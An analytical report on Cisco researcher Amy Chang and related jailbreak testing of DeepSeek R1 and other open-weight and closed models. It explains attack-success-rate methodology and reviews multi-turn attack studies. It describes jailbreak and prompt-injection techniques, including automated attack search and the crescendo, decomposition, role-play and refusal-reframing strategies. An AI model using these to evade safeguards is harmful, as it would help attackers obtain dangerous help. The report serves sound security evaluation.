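# Amy Chang on jailbreak testing of DeepSeek R1 and the security of open-weight models

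## Amy Chang's work at Cisco and what a jailbreak test measures

Amy Chang leads AI threat intelligence and security research at Cisco, the American networking and security company. Her team attacks large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and publishes how often the attacks work. Some of this research covers open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish several prominent ones, and Chang has written about the risks companies and governments take when they adopt them.

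Users of a closed model, by contrast, reach it only through its provider's service, so the provider can watch for abuse, close an account or fix a weakness for everyone at once. An open-weight release gives up that control, but it lets a company run the model on its own machines without sending data to anyone. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that the loss of control is permanent, and that users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private systems that nobody monitors.

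The attacks are mostly jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported that DeepSeek R1, a new Chinese open-weight model, had blocked none of 50 harmful prompts. Chang was not among the six people Cisco credited with that test. Her name appears on later studies of longer conversations and of where a model's parameters came from.

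### From Chinese cyber strategy to AI models

Chang studied international relations at Brown and public policy at Harvard, and her first published work was on China. In December 2014, as a research associate at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, she published *Warring State*, a study of China's cybersecurity strategy. She drew on Chinese- and English-language newspapers, official speeches and government statements, and interviews with American officials and scholars.

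The paper's main claim is that the Chinese Communist Party's need to stay in power drives what China does in cyberspace. Chang traced several activities to that need: spying on foreign companies to support economic growth, censorship and propaganda to protect the Party's authority at home, and military preparation for a conflict in which networks would be targets. She thought China's aims were more diffuse and mostly domestic, whereas many Americans believed its hacking was aimed specifically at the United States. She also described a disorganised system in which agencies competed for resources and influence despite President Xi Jinping's efforts to coordinate them. She therefore advised Washington that Chinese behaviour would not change until the incentives did, and that a policy confined to cyberspace could not change them.

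Chang's article on the Party's internet controls followed in April 2015, in *China Brief Vol 15 Issue 8*, alongside pieces by Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Joe McReynolds and others. All of this writing is about a state's motives. It predates modern language models and offers no evidence on whether a model from a Chinese company is safe to run. In their August 2026 study, Chang and three colleagues treat a publisher's home country as an incomplete guide to a model's technical origin.

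Between the think tank and Cisco, Chang worked in government, banking and insurance. She was staff director of the House Foreign Affairs Committee's subcommittee on Asia and the Pacific, where she handled federal oversight and legislation on the region's politics, security and economics, according to Middlebury's faculty profile, *Amy Chang*. At JPMorgan Chase she was an executive director in global cybersecurity operations and led teams that gathered intelligence on threats to the bank. She also served as an intelligence officer in the US Navy Reserve. She was director of security and product at Resilience, a cyber insurer, according to R Street Institute's *Amy Chang*, a profile from a later think-tank fellowship. She now teaches cybersecurity at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies while working at Cisco.

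Chang's background is more in policy and intelligence than in machine learning. That fits the audience for the Cisco studies, which are written for people who must decide whether to buy, permit or deploy a model. Much of the text is about what those people should ask for.

### Robust Intelligence and AI Defense

Cisco gained much of its capacity for this research by buying Robust Intelligence, an AI security startup. It announced the deal in August 2024, and neither company disclosed the price. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco snaps up AI model and data security startup Robust Intelligence* (2024) noted that Cisco had already invested in the startup. The purchase closed on 24 September, according to an update to Cisco's *Fortifying the future of security for AI* (2024). Robust Intelligence had worked on automated jailbreaking, including a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning, which uses AI to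 find the attacks. Its co-founder and chief executive, Yaron Singer, is the first person credited on the DeepSeek R1 test.

The startup's technology is also at the core of AI Defense, a product that Cisco (2025) announced on 15 January 2025, the same month as the R1 test. Before a company deploys a model, AI Defense runs automated attacks against it to check for hundreds of possible safety and security faults. Once the model is in use, AI Defense filters the model's inputs and outputs, looking for leaks of sensitive data and for prompt injection.

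Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions in place of those of its operator, the business running it. It overlaps with jailbreaking, but a jailbreak gets round the developer's safety training rather than the operator's instructions. Injection works because a language model receives both its operator's instructions and a stranger's input as text, and cannot reliably separate trusted text from untrusted text. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of an injection in 2023 that exposed the hidden instructions and codename, "Sydney", of Microsoft's chatbot, Bing Chat. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software vulnerabilities, puts prompt injection first on its list for applications built on language models.

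Safeguards against either attack are called guardrails. A developer can train a guardrail into the model, so that the model declines harmful requests, or someone can add one outside the model, as a filter that inspects each prompt and reply. Cisco sells the second kind, and in its launch announcement it contrasted AI Defense with the safety guardrails built into individual models.

Cisco has a commercial interest in what its researchers find, because every report that trained-in guardrails fail also gives businesses a reason to buy added ones. The post on DeepSeek R1 by Singer, Karbasi and colleagues openly recommends third-party guardrails to businesses and describes its testing method as similar to the one in AI Defense. In the 2026 conference presentation *AI Security at Cisco and Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework*, Chang listed advising the AI Defense product lines among her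 team's duties. One of her slides compares Cisco's classification of AI threats with rival classifications on seven criteria. Cisco's gets a "yes" on all seven, and no rival gets more than one.

None of this makes the attack figures wrong, and a security company has good reason to be careful with numbers that customers may check. The company's interest matters more when judging the remedy it recommends. Singer and colleagues showed that the guardrails trained into R1 failed under attack, then recommended adding others, but they reported no test of R1 with an added guardrail. Buyers therefore cannot use their figures to estimate how much protection one would provide.

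### Who wrote which study

Press coverage tends to credit "Cisco" with all of this research, which hides that different people did different parts of it. The R1 post names Yaron Singer, Amin Karbasi, Paul Kassianik, Mahdi Sabbaghi, Hamed Hassani and George Pappas, and describes their work as a collaboration between Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania.

Chang is the lead author of *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, the November 2025 study that tested eight open-weight models with attacks carried out over whole conversations. VentureBeat's *AI models block 87% of single attacks* lists Chang, Nicholas Conley, Harish Santhanalakshmi Ganesan and Adam Swanda as authors. Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco* names only Chang and Conley as authors and calls the other two contributors. *Proprietary Problems*, the companion study of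 15 closed models published in May 2026, lists only Conley and Chang, in that order.

In the August 2026 study *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues compared Nvidia's Nemotron models with Alibaba's Qwen models to see whether shared ancestry leaves measurable traces. Chang and Ankit Garg work at Cisco, while Manish Shah and Jonah Leshin work at VAIL, a company with its own method of fingerprinting models.

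### The State of AI Security reports

Cisco also publishes an annual survey, *State of AI Security*. The first edition came out in March 2025 and covered threats, policy and Cisco's own research. The threats section discussed prompt injection, the poisoning of training data and attacks that extract training data from a finished model. The policy section counted more than 700 AI-related bills introduced in the United States in 2024 and described a patchwork of state rules in the absence of federal ones. The research section included the R1 test and work on fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model for a particular use, which can weaken the model's safety training. When Cisco announced the report, it credited this research to its AI security team and named no individual, so we have no good reason to attribute the first edition to Chang.

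For the second edition, however, Cisco (2026) thanked Chang, Tiffany Saade and Emile Antone by name, and IT Brew's *AI risks are getting more sophisticated* described Chang as a lead contributor. Antone is a senior product marketing manager for AI Defense, according to the invitation to Cisco's webinar *Unpacking the State of AI Security in 2026* (2026), which Antone and Chang presented with a vice president of product marketing.

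The 2025 edition said that AI agents, programs in which a model takes actions on its own, seemed ripe for exploitation. The 2026 edition put more emphasis on harm that had already occurred, citing numerous reports of compromised AI systems and AI-assisted attacks from the second half of 2025. It also gave more room to agents and to the supply chain of models, datasets and tools that companies download from outside sources, and it compared the policies of the United States, the European Union and China. It criticized most model repositories for offering no cryptographic proof of who trained a model or which country it came from. Chang told IT Brew that hosts such as Hugging Face, the largest of these repositories, should run what security checks they can, and that companies downloading models share the responsibility.

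In the survey behind the edition's headline figures, 83 percent of organisations planned to deploy AI agents, but only 29 percent felt ready to do so securely. Cisco had also cited 29 percent when it launched AI Defense in January 2025, but that figure came from an earlier survey and referred to firms that felt fully equipped to detect and prevent tampering with AI. The two figures measure different things, so their match is not evidence of a trend. Both also reflect firms' opinions of their own readiness, which are much weaker evidence than a count of successful attacks.

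### How a jailbreak test produces a number

Attack success rate, or ASR, is that count expressed as a percentage. To compute it, a tester needs a set of "behaviours", which are specific harmful tasks that the model should refuse. The R1 test drew its set from HarmBench, a public benchmark that many researchers use. Singer and colleagues describe HarmBench as 400 behaviours in seven categories, including cybercrime and misinformation, while Conley and Chang give the total as 510. The first figure covers only the text behaviours, and the second adds 110 that involve images. HarmBench tests each behaviour in a single turn, with one prompt and one reply.

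Suppose a library runs a chatbot that must never give away the ending of a detective novel, and a tester tries to extract the endings of 50 novels with one prompt for each. Conley and Chang's scheme would record a 1 each time the chatbot declines, because the defence has held, and a 0 each time it names the murderer, because the attack has worked. If the chatbot names the murderer in 10 of the 50 novels, the attack success rate (ASR) is 20 percent.

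Some replies are harder to score. The chatbot might agree to answer but name the wrong character, in which case it has not refused but the ending is still secret. A scorer who counts every non-refusal as a success will report a higher ASR than one who checks whether the answer is correct, and checking answers to real harmful requests takes expertise. Singer and colleagues used software to detect refusals and had people verify the jailbreaks. They reported that every prompt obtained "an affirmative answer", which is a weaker claim than saying that every answer would have helped a criminal.

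The other big choice is what to count. A tester can report the share of *attempts* that worked, or the share of *behaviours* for which at least one attempt worked. Say the tester makes 20 attempts on each novel and exactly one of them succeeds every time. The ASR is 5 percent by attempts and 100 percent by behaviours, for the same chatbot on the same day. More generally, if each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of working, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts works is

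$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p$ at 5 percent and $k$ at 20, that comes to about 64 percent. Real attack programs use failed attempts to refine later ones, so the attempts are not independent and the true figure may well be higher. Both ways of counting are legitimate. A behaviour count shows whether a determined attacker eventually gets through, while an attempt count shows how often a given prompt succeeds. Percentages of the two kinds are therefore not directly comparable.

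The wording of a prompt also affects the attack success rate (ASR). *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success* (2025) measured ASR on the same models while changing one element of the prompt at a time. In one comparison on Llama 2, an older open-weight model from Meta, the rate was 2 percent with an instruction template around the request and 0.3 percent without it. The paper warns against using ASR uncritically to measure how vulnerable a model is.

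Conley and Chang cite a meta-analysis by Ren and colleagues, which found that scores on many safety benchmarks, including those that use a fixed set of attacks, correlate with a model's general capability. A newer model may therefore score better on such a test simply because it is more capable. The correlation was much weaker for tests in which the attack adapts to the model, which is one reason to prefer them.

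Conley and Chang also say they tested the models without the operator's instructions or content filters that a finished product would normally have. Their single-turn ASR is the share of prompts that succeeded, out of 2,006 for each model. Singer and colleagues' figure for R1 is instead the percentage of sampled HarmBench behaviours for which an automated search found a jailbreak.

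## What the DeepSeek R1 test showed

Singer and colleagues published their results on 31 January 2025, less than two weeks after DeepSeek released R1. R1 is a reasoning model, so it writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. It had become famous because it roughly matched o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, at a reported training cost of about $6 million. Singer and colleagues wanted to know whether DeepSeek had kept its costs down at the expense of safety.

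### How the test worked

The team sampled 50 of HarmBench's 400 behaviours at random and ran an automated jailbreaking algorithm on R1 and five other models. Four days later the same six people published a technical paper, *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), which Cisco (2025) presented as an expansion of the post. The paper described an algorithm that could send a model up to 240 prompts for each behaviour, and one working prompt counted as a success. The post's statement that R1 "failed to block a single harmful prompt" is therefore easy to misread. At least one prompt got through for every behaviour, but R1 may have refused many others.

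The researchers set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words, to 0. A language model writes one word or piece of a word at a time, computing a probability for every candidate. At a high temperature it sometimes picks an unlikely one, while at 0 it always picks the most probable, so the same prompt gets much the same reply each time. This makes results easier to repeat, but it leaves out the possibility that in ordinary use a model that refuses once may comply when the user asks again. Chance still had some effect on two of the scores in the paper, because the researchers could not set the temperature to 0 for o1-preview, the early version of o1, and the content filter on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro blocked replies inconsistently even at 0.

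The whole assessment cost less than $50, which may be the most worrying number in the post because almost anyone could afford the same attack.

### The scores

The table lists the scores from the post's chart beside those from the paper. Each attack success rate (ASR) is the share of the 50 behaviours for which the algorithm found a jailbreak.

| Model | Developer | ASR in the post | 95% interval | ASR in the paper |
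|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 100% (50 of 50) | 93–100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 96% (48) | 86–99.5% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 86% (43) | 73–94% | 86% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 64% (32) | 49–77% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 36% (18) | 23–51% | 36% |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 26% (13) | 15–40% | 56% |

The intervals, calculated here from the counts, account for chance in the selection of the 50 behaviours. If the algorithm could jailbreak R1 on only 92.9 percent of such behaviours, it would still succeed on all 50 about one time in forty, because $0.929^{50} \approx 0.025$. Rates much lower than 92.9 percent are hard to reconcile with the result.

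Llama refused two behaviours that R1 did not. If the two models were equally weak, both refusals would still come from the same model half the time, so the test does not distinguish R1 from Llama. GPT-4o resisted on seven behaviours. If it and R1 were equally weak, all seven would come from the same model only once in 64 tries, so R1 is probably somewhat weaker than GPT-4o. The gap between R1 and o1-preview is 37 behaviours, which is far too large to be due to chance.

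The o1-preview score has a different problem, which is that it rose from 26 percent in the post to 56 percent in the paper while the other five scores stayed the same. Luck in the sample probably doesn't explain the rise, since the interval for 56 percent runs from 41 to 70 and does not overlap with the interval for 26 percent. A change in the attack could explain it. Sabbaghi and colleagues compare their 56 percent with the 16 percent OpenAI had reported, not with the post's figure. With the paper's figure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted best, and the gap between R1 and o1-preview shrinks from 74 points to 44, which is still far more than chance would produce.

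Some of the coverage misreported these results. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* attributed GPT-4o's 86 percent to "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that does not exist. Dyos (2025), in Fortune's *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*, described the 50 items as common jailbreak prompts, when they were harmful tasks for which the algorithm wrote its own prompts. The worst error was in *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, which reversed the scores and stated that GPT-4o blocked 86 percent of harmful prompts and Gemini 64 percent. GPT-4o blocked 14 percent, so the mistake made its lead over R1 look six times as large as it was, in an article that urged President Trump to ban DeepSeek. CX Today read the chart correctly and noted that R1 did not do considerably worse than Llama or GPT-4o.

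Chang does not appear to have commented publicly on the R1 test. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested open-weight models that November, using a later DeepSeek model, v3.1, rather than R1.

### Did cheap training weaken R1?

Singer and colleagues argued that R1 had failed on every behaviour, while other leading models had shown at least partial resistance. They took this to suggest that DeepSeek's cost-saving methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". They meant chain-of-thought self-evaluation (the written-out reasoning), reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one.

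The first premise holds if "failed" means that one prompt in a long series got through. The second is true but makes Llama sound more resistant than it was, since it resisted on only two behaviours out of 50. The conclusion does not follow from either premise. Meta released Llama 3.1 months before R1 existed and did not use R1's training method, yet Llama scored almost as badly. OpenAI had also trained o1-preview to reason, and it ranked first or second in resistance, depending on which of its two scores is right.

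Distillation is an especially unlikely explanation for the results. According to the post, DeepSeek used it to make smaller models from the full 671-billion-parameter one, so it cannot have made the full model less safe. The post does not specify the size of the R1 model that the team attacked, and a reader asked about this in the comments.

Part of the difference between models may also come from content filters rather than training. According to Sabbaghi and colleagues, o1-preview and Gemini had their providers' filters switched on, while Llama ran without Llama Guard, Meta's separate filter.

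To show what caused R1's result, researchers would need to train four copies of one model: one with reasoning training, one with safety training, one with both and one with neither. Both copies given safety training would get the same amount. Trying the same attack on the same behaviours in all four would show whether reasoning training weakens safety training or whether DeepSeek had done too little safety training. Testing whether low cost matters would take further runs that changed only the budget.

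*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's technical report, comes closest to this experiment by comparing R1 with V3, DeepSeek's ordinary chat model, which was built from the same base model. Without a filter, V3 gave safe replies to 67 percent of HarmBench requests and R1 to 35 percent. On the company's in-house questions, jailbreaks raised V3's share of unsafe answers from 17.6 to 36.4 percent, and R1's from 25.2 to 85.9 percent. DeepSeek attributed R1's HarmBench score to copyright-related requests, such as those for song lyrics. That explanation does not cover Cisco's result if the post used the same sample as the paper, which drew its 50 tasks from HarmBench's "standard" behaviours, a separate group from the copyright ones.

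Other researchers found mixed results. In *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, a study by two University of California campuses and Cisco's research arm, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave R1 and V3 harmful requests without the attack used in the R1 test. R1 was safer on a broad set of policy questions, with 51.6 percent safe replies against V3's 38.8 percent. It was much less safe on requests to misuse a code interpreter, with 49.6 percent against V3's 82.2 percent. They also compared Llama 3.3 with a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs, and the fine-tuned version was less safe on all four benchmarks. So distillation may well have weakened the small R1 models, though it cannot explain the large model's results.

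Two later papers help to separate the effects of reasoning training from those of neglecting safety. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that training a model on harmless reasoning problems can make it more willing to comply with harmful requests, and that including a small amount of safety reasoning in the training largely fixes this. *Beyond SFT* (2025) used reinforcement learning to make a small distilled R1 model safer, so reinforcement learning is not itself the cause. Sabbaghi and colleagues' own results also suggest that safety training matters. Their attack worked on 88 percent of behaviours for Llama-3-8B, a small Meta model, and on 44 percent for a version that other researchers had trained further to resist attacks.

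The most plausible explanation is that reasoning training can weaken a model's refusals, and that DeepSeek did not do enough to restore them. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found "some evidence" that R1 is substantially less safe than V3, and called R1's failures unsurprising in a model without extensive safety training. None of these studies tests whether a small budget caused the failures.

### Objections to the test

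Several readers who commented on Cisco's post thought the test was unfair to a downloadable model, because a business using one is supposed to add its own filters. DeepSeek also advises anyone offering R1 as a service to add a filter. Its own filter checks each conversation against a list of keywords and sends any match to V3 for review. With this filter, R1's share of safe HarmBench replies rose from 35 to 89.3 percent. Cisco's post gave no figure for R1 with a filter. The filter also raised R1's refusals on DeepSeek's in-house questions from 5.6 to 27.3 percent, and DeepSeek considers a refusal less useful than a safe answer with a warning.

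The objection is therefore a good one for a bank that wants a customer-service chatbot, since R1's score of 100 percent is weak evidence about the finished product. The objection does not apply to someone who downloads R1 to misuse it, because that person will not install a filter.

A second objection is that a compliant answer may do no harm. The paper's scoring was stricter than the post's phrase "an affirmative answer" suggests, because the automated judge had to reject vague or very short replies. But it accepted code with errors, so an answer could count as a success without working. Zhou and colleagues tried to measure how useful compliant answers are by having models write manipulative messages to a simulated victim. On a scale from 0 to 5, R1's skill averaged 2.89 and V3's 2.17. An AI grader assigned these scores and no real person was deceived, but the results suggest that a more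 capable model gives more useful help once it complies.

Readers also asked for examples and the procedure, since the post included neither the prompts nor R1's replies. The paper partly met this request with a full description of the algorithm and public code. Others can now repeat the attack, but doing so would not show them how the team scored R1's replies to the original 50 prompts. Independent tests of DeepSeek's models are better evidence about the scoring than anything Cisco could add.

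### Later tests of DeepSeek models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US federal standards agency NIST, ran one of them, an evaluation of three DeepSeek models published on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, R1-0528, an updated R1 and the most secure of the three, responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The announcement is openly partisan, with the Commerce Secretary declaring that "American AI dominates", but a gap of 86 percentage points is hard to attribute to partisanship.

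The American group included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. If the 8 percent is a plain average over all four American models, gpt-oss cannot have exceeded 32 percent, even if the other three never failed. In that case, open weights alone would not explain DeepSeek's result. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, has since done better too. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, tested without an added filter, refused most malicious cyber requests even under public jailbreaks, and that the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

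DeepSeek's models have changed since R1, though perhaps less than they seem to have. In May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine of FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, tested the company's newer V4-Pro on requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. They reported in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that the model refused every harmful request they made directly, but that under three simple attacks, between 98 and 100 percent of attempts succeeded in every domain. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers had substance.

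Struppek and colleagues accessed V4-Pro through DeepSeek's official service, where the company could have applied a filter like the one it recommends to others. If it did, the filter did not stop them. One of the three attacks was a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged on V4-Pro. DeepSeek can still block that jailbreak on its own service, but it cannot patch the copies people have already downloaded.

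## Attacks spread over a conversation, on open-weight and closed models

Every attempt in the R1 test was a single prompt. Chang's own studies added multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker stays in one conversation and adapts each message to the model's last reply. Her team ran them on eight open-weight models in 2025 and on 15 closed models in 2026, and most of the models did worse against them than against single prompts.

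### Why a model gives way over several turns

The library chatbot must not give away the ending of a detective novel, so it refuses when a reader asks who the murderer is. A more patient reader asks which characters lied about where they were, then which of those stood to inherit, then which of those knew about the poison. The chatbot answers each as an ordinary question about the plot, and after the third answer only one name is left. A safeguard that checks messages one at a time misses this because no single message asks for the ending.

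*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a simple classifier trained to tell harmful from harmless exchanges by looking at a Llama model's internal activity. It was right on 99.7 percent of single-turn examples. But when the model was given the whole of a gradually escalating conversation, its activity during the harmful reply looked more like the harmless examples. The paper suggests this may be why gradual attacks work, since no single step looks harmful enough to set off a refusal.

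A longer conversation alone does not seem to make an attack more likely to succeed. *SoK* (2026), a study of why these attacks work, compared three approaches on four models. Repeating a refused request with small changes of wording worked about as well as asking once, while building up to the request from safe topics worked better on every model. These results suggest that the order of the messages matters more than their number, although VentureBeat concluded from Chang's 2025 study that models are "susceptible to persistence itself".

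Chang gave a more general explanation in Network World's *Cisco research finds standard AI safety benchmarks miss the real threat* (2026). Language models predict the next piece of text by probability, so they will sometimes produce text their developers did not intend, and testing cannot rule this out. This is equally true of single prompts, so it does not explain why attacks spread over a conversation work better.

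Both Cisco studies used the same five strategies. In crescendo, the attacker starts with harmless requests and escalates in small steps. Decomposition splits a harmful task into innocent-looking parts, as the library reader did. In role-play, the attacker adopts a persona, and in contextual ambiguity, the attacker keeps the real purpose vague. In refusal reframing, the attacker answers a refusal with a new justification.

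### Eight open-weight models

For *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang and colleagues sent each model 1,024 single prompts, drawn at random from a private database. For the multi-turn test, they defined 96 harmful aims and pursued each with all five strategies, in conversations that averaged 5 to 10 turns. The single-turn attack success rate (ASR) below is the share of prompts that worked, and the multi-turn rate is the share of conversations in which the attacker achieved the aim. The ratios are this report's own calculations.

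| Model | Developer | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | Mistral | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | DeepSeek | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu AI | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 |
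| Gemma 3 1B | Google | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 |
| Average | | 13.11% | 64.21% | 4.9 |

The study describes the increase as "2x to 10x", but its figures range from 1.7 to 8.5 times. VentureBeat exaggerated the increase further by reporting a climb "from 13% to 92%", which compares the average single-turn rate with the highest multi-turn rate. The average rate rose from 13 to 64 percent, and the rate for Mistral's model rose from 22 to 93 percent.

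Success rates varied little between strategies and far more between models. Averaged over the eight models, the five strategies all succeeded between 61 and 66 percent of the time, so a defence that stopped only one would leave an attacker four others that work about as well.

### What the gap measures

The fivefold increase may not be due to conversation alone, because the two tests also differed in other ways. The single prompts were fixed in advance, so the attacker could not learn from a refusal as it could in the conversations. Such learning can help even without a conversation, since the algorithm in the R1 test refined its single prompts after each failure.

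The single-turn and multi-turn tests also used different harmful requests. If the 96 multi-turn aims were easier than the requests in the 1,024 single-turn prompts, that alone would raise the multi-turn rate. *MultiBreak* (2026) made a fairer comparison by using the same harmful aims for both kinds of attack, and the multi-turn attacks still exposed more weaknesses. Chang and colleagues are therefore probably right that multi-turn attacks work better, but their figures are a poor guide to how much better.

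It is also unclear how many conversations they ran. The study gives a total of 499 "across all models", or about 62 for each. That is too few if the rates are plain shares of conversations, because a rate of 92.78 percent requires at least 97 conversations (90 successes), and the same calculation for all eight models gives a total of at least 833. It is more plausible that they ran 499 per model, because 96 aims times five strategies is 480, but none of the published rates is an exact share of 499 either. With 499 conversations per model, chance would move a rate by at most about 4 percentage points either way, compared with 12 points for 62.

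GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, both wrote the attacks and judged whether they had worked. A stronger attacker might well have succeeded more often, so the reported success rates could be too low. A weak judge can also produce false positives and false negatives, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge in a disclaimer that there may be both. Using one model in both roles made the assessment consistent. They thought it also made the assessment objective, but they don't report having people check the verdicts.

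Gemma had by far the lowest success rate for multi-turn attacks, which Chang and colleagues credited to Google's attention to safety. Another possible explanation is the model's size. The Gemma tested has only 1 billion parameters, against 70 billion for the Llama model, and may have been too weak to follow a long conversation and produce what the attacker wanted. It also did worse than average on single prompts, which would be odd if its safety training were unusually good. Testing a larger Gemma would help settle this, and the study recommends comparing different sizes from the same family.

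Chang and colleagues credited Google as part of a broader claim that developers' priorities explain the gaps. They inferred this from the companies' technical reports, noting for example that Meta leaves developers "in the driver seat" on safety and that Mistral's model has no moderation mechanisms. The guess is reasonable, but they tested only eight models and did not compare training methods directly. By their own account Meta and Microsoft had both taken steps against malicious fine-tuning, yet Llama had one of the widest gaps and Phi-4 the highest ratio.

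### Fifteen closed models

*Proprietary Problems*, which Conley and Chang published in May 2026, extended the comparison to closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They tested the models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks. The table shows nine of the 15 models. The other six had multi-turn rates between 12 and 16 percent.

| Model | Developer | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change in points |
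|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | xAI | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | xAI | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Nova Micro | Amazon | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | Amazon | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
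| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 look almost equally safe on single prompts, but GPT-5.4 gave way more than twice as often in conversation. This is the best evidence for Conley and Chang's main point, that a buyer who sees only single-turn scores may choose the wrong model. Small differences mean less. Each model faced about 466 attacks, so an observed rate $p$ has a 95 percent margin of roughly

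$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{466}}$$

For Claude Opus 4.5 that is about 3 points, too wide to rank it above Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 13.36 percent.

The Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts, which is strange. An attacker who can hold a conversation can open with the best single prompt available, so the most effective multi-turn attack on a given aim cannot do worse than the most effective single-turn one. When a model scores better over several turns, the reason must lie in the test. The single prompts may have been harder to resist, and Conley and Chang say that their team chose some of them for their high success rates. The Nova models may also have been worse at following long exchanges, as Gemma may have been. Either way, Nova 2 Lite's 7.89 percent on multi-turn attacks does not make it the safest of the 15 models, because a third of the single prompts worked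 on it.

Turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut its multi-turn rate by 44.83 points. Reasoning therefore does not always make a model easier to jailbreak, which fits the mixed evidence on R1. Conley and Chang want providers to publish the safety effects of such settings, since a customer might turn reasoning off to save time or money without knowing how that affects safety. They compared the two modes on only one model and did not investigate why the rate fell.

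The multi-turn rates in the two studies are not directly comparable, because Chang and colleagues counted conversations while Conley and Chang counted attacks, at about 4.8 per conversation. However, an "attack" in the 2026 study may be what the 2025 study called a conversation, since the 2026 study had about 97 conversations per model, close to the 96 aims in the 2025 study. Conley and Chang do not say whether it is.

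### Whether open weights are to blame

Openness alone does not explain the weakness that the 2025 study found in open-weight models, since Grok and Gemini are closed and did as badly under multi-turn attacks as some open-weight models. In Cisco's blog post on the 2026 study, Conley and Chang called the weakness a structural property of current models and "not an artifact of open-weight alignment choices or capability-first development". They also repeated the claim that labs which emphasise safety tend to have narrower gaps, but Gemini 3 Pro had the largest increase of all in 2026, and Google had been the leading example of such a lab in 2025.

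Ten of the 15 closed models had lower multi-turn rates than Gemma, the best of the open-weight ones, so the results do not show that openness makes no difference. These closed models were also newer, and some providers may have run content filters that the testers could not turn off. These two studies cannot show how much of the difference comes from age, filters, training or the counting method.

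Unlike the developer of a closed model, the developer of an open-weight model cannot fix or recall copies that people have downloaded. xAI could turn on reasoning for every Grok user, but Mistral could not make such a change to downloaded copies of Large-2. Chang's team does not tell companies to avoid open-weight models, but advises them to find out which safeguards a model lacks and add them. VentureBeat pointed out that Cisco itself distributes an open-weight model, Foundation-Sec-8B, for cybersecurity work.

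### Cisco's leaderboard

Cisco launched its LLM Security Leaderboard, a free public ranking, on 23 March 2026. Sambamoorthy, Chang and Conley explained that a model's score is the average of its single-turn and multi-turn resistance, where resistance is the share of attacks that failed. Cisco labels scores of 85 percent or more "excellent" and scores below 50 percent "poor". Because Cisco ranks open-weight and closed models by the same method, the leaderboard is a better way to compare them than the two separate studies, although the problem of providers' filters remains.

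Ortiz (2026) reports in *Anthropic takes 8 spots in top 10 most secure LLMs* that Anthropic held eight of the top ten places at launch, with Claude Opus 4.5 first. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Nano took the other two, so all ten were closed models. Two Mistral models came last, and the bottom ten also included models from DeepSeek, Cohere, Qwen and xAI. Cisco adds models on a rolling basis, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released newer ones since, so the March ranking is no longer a guide for a company buying a model today.

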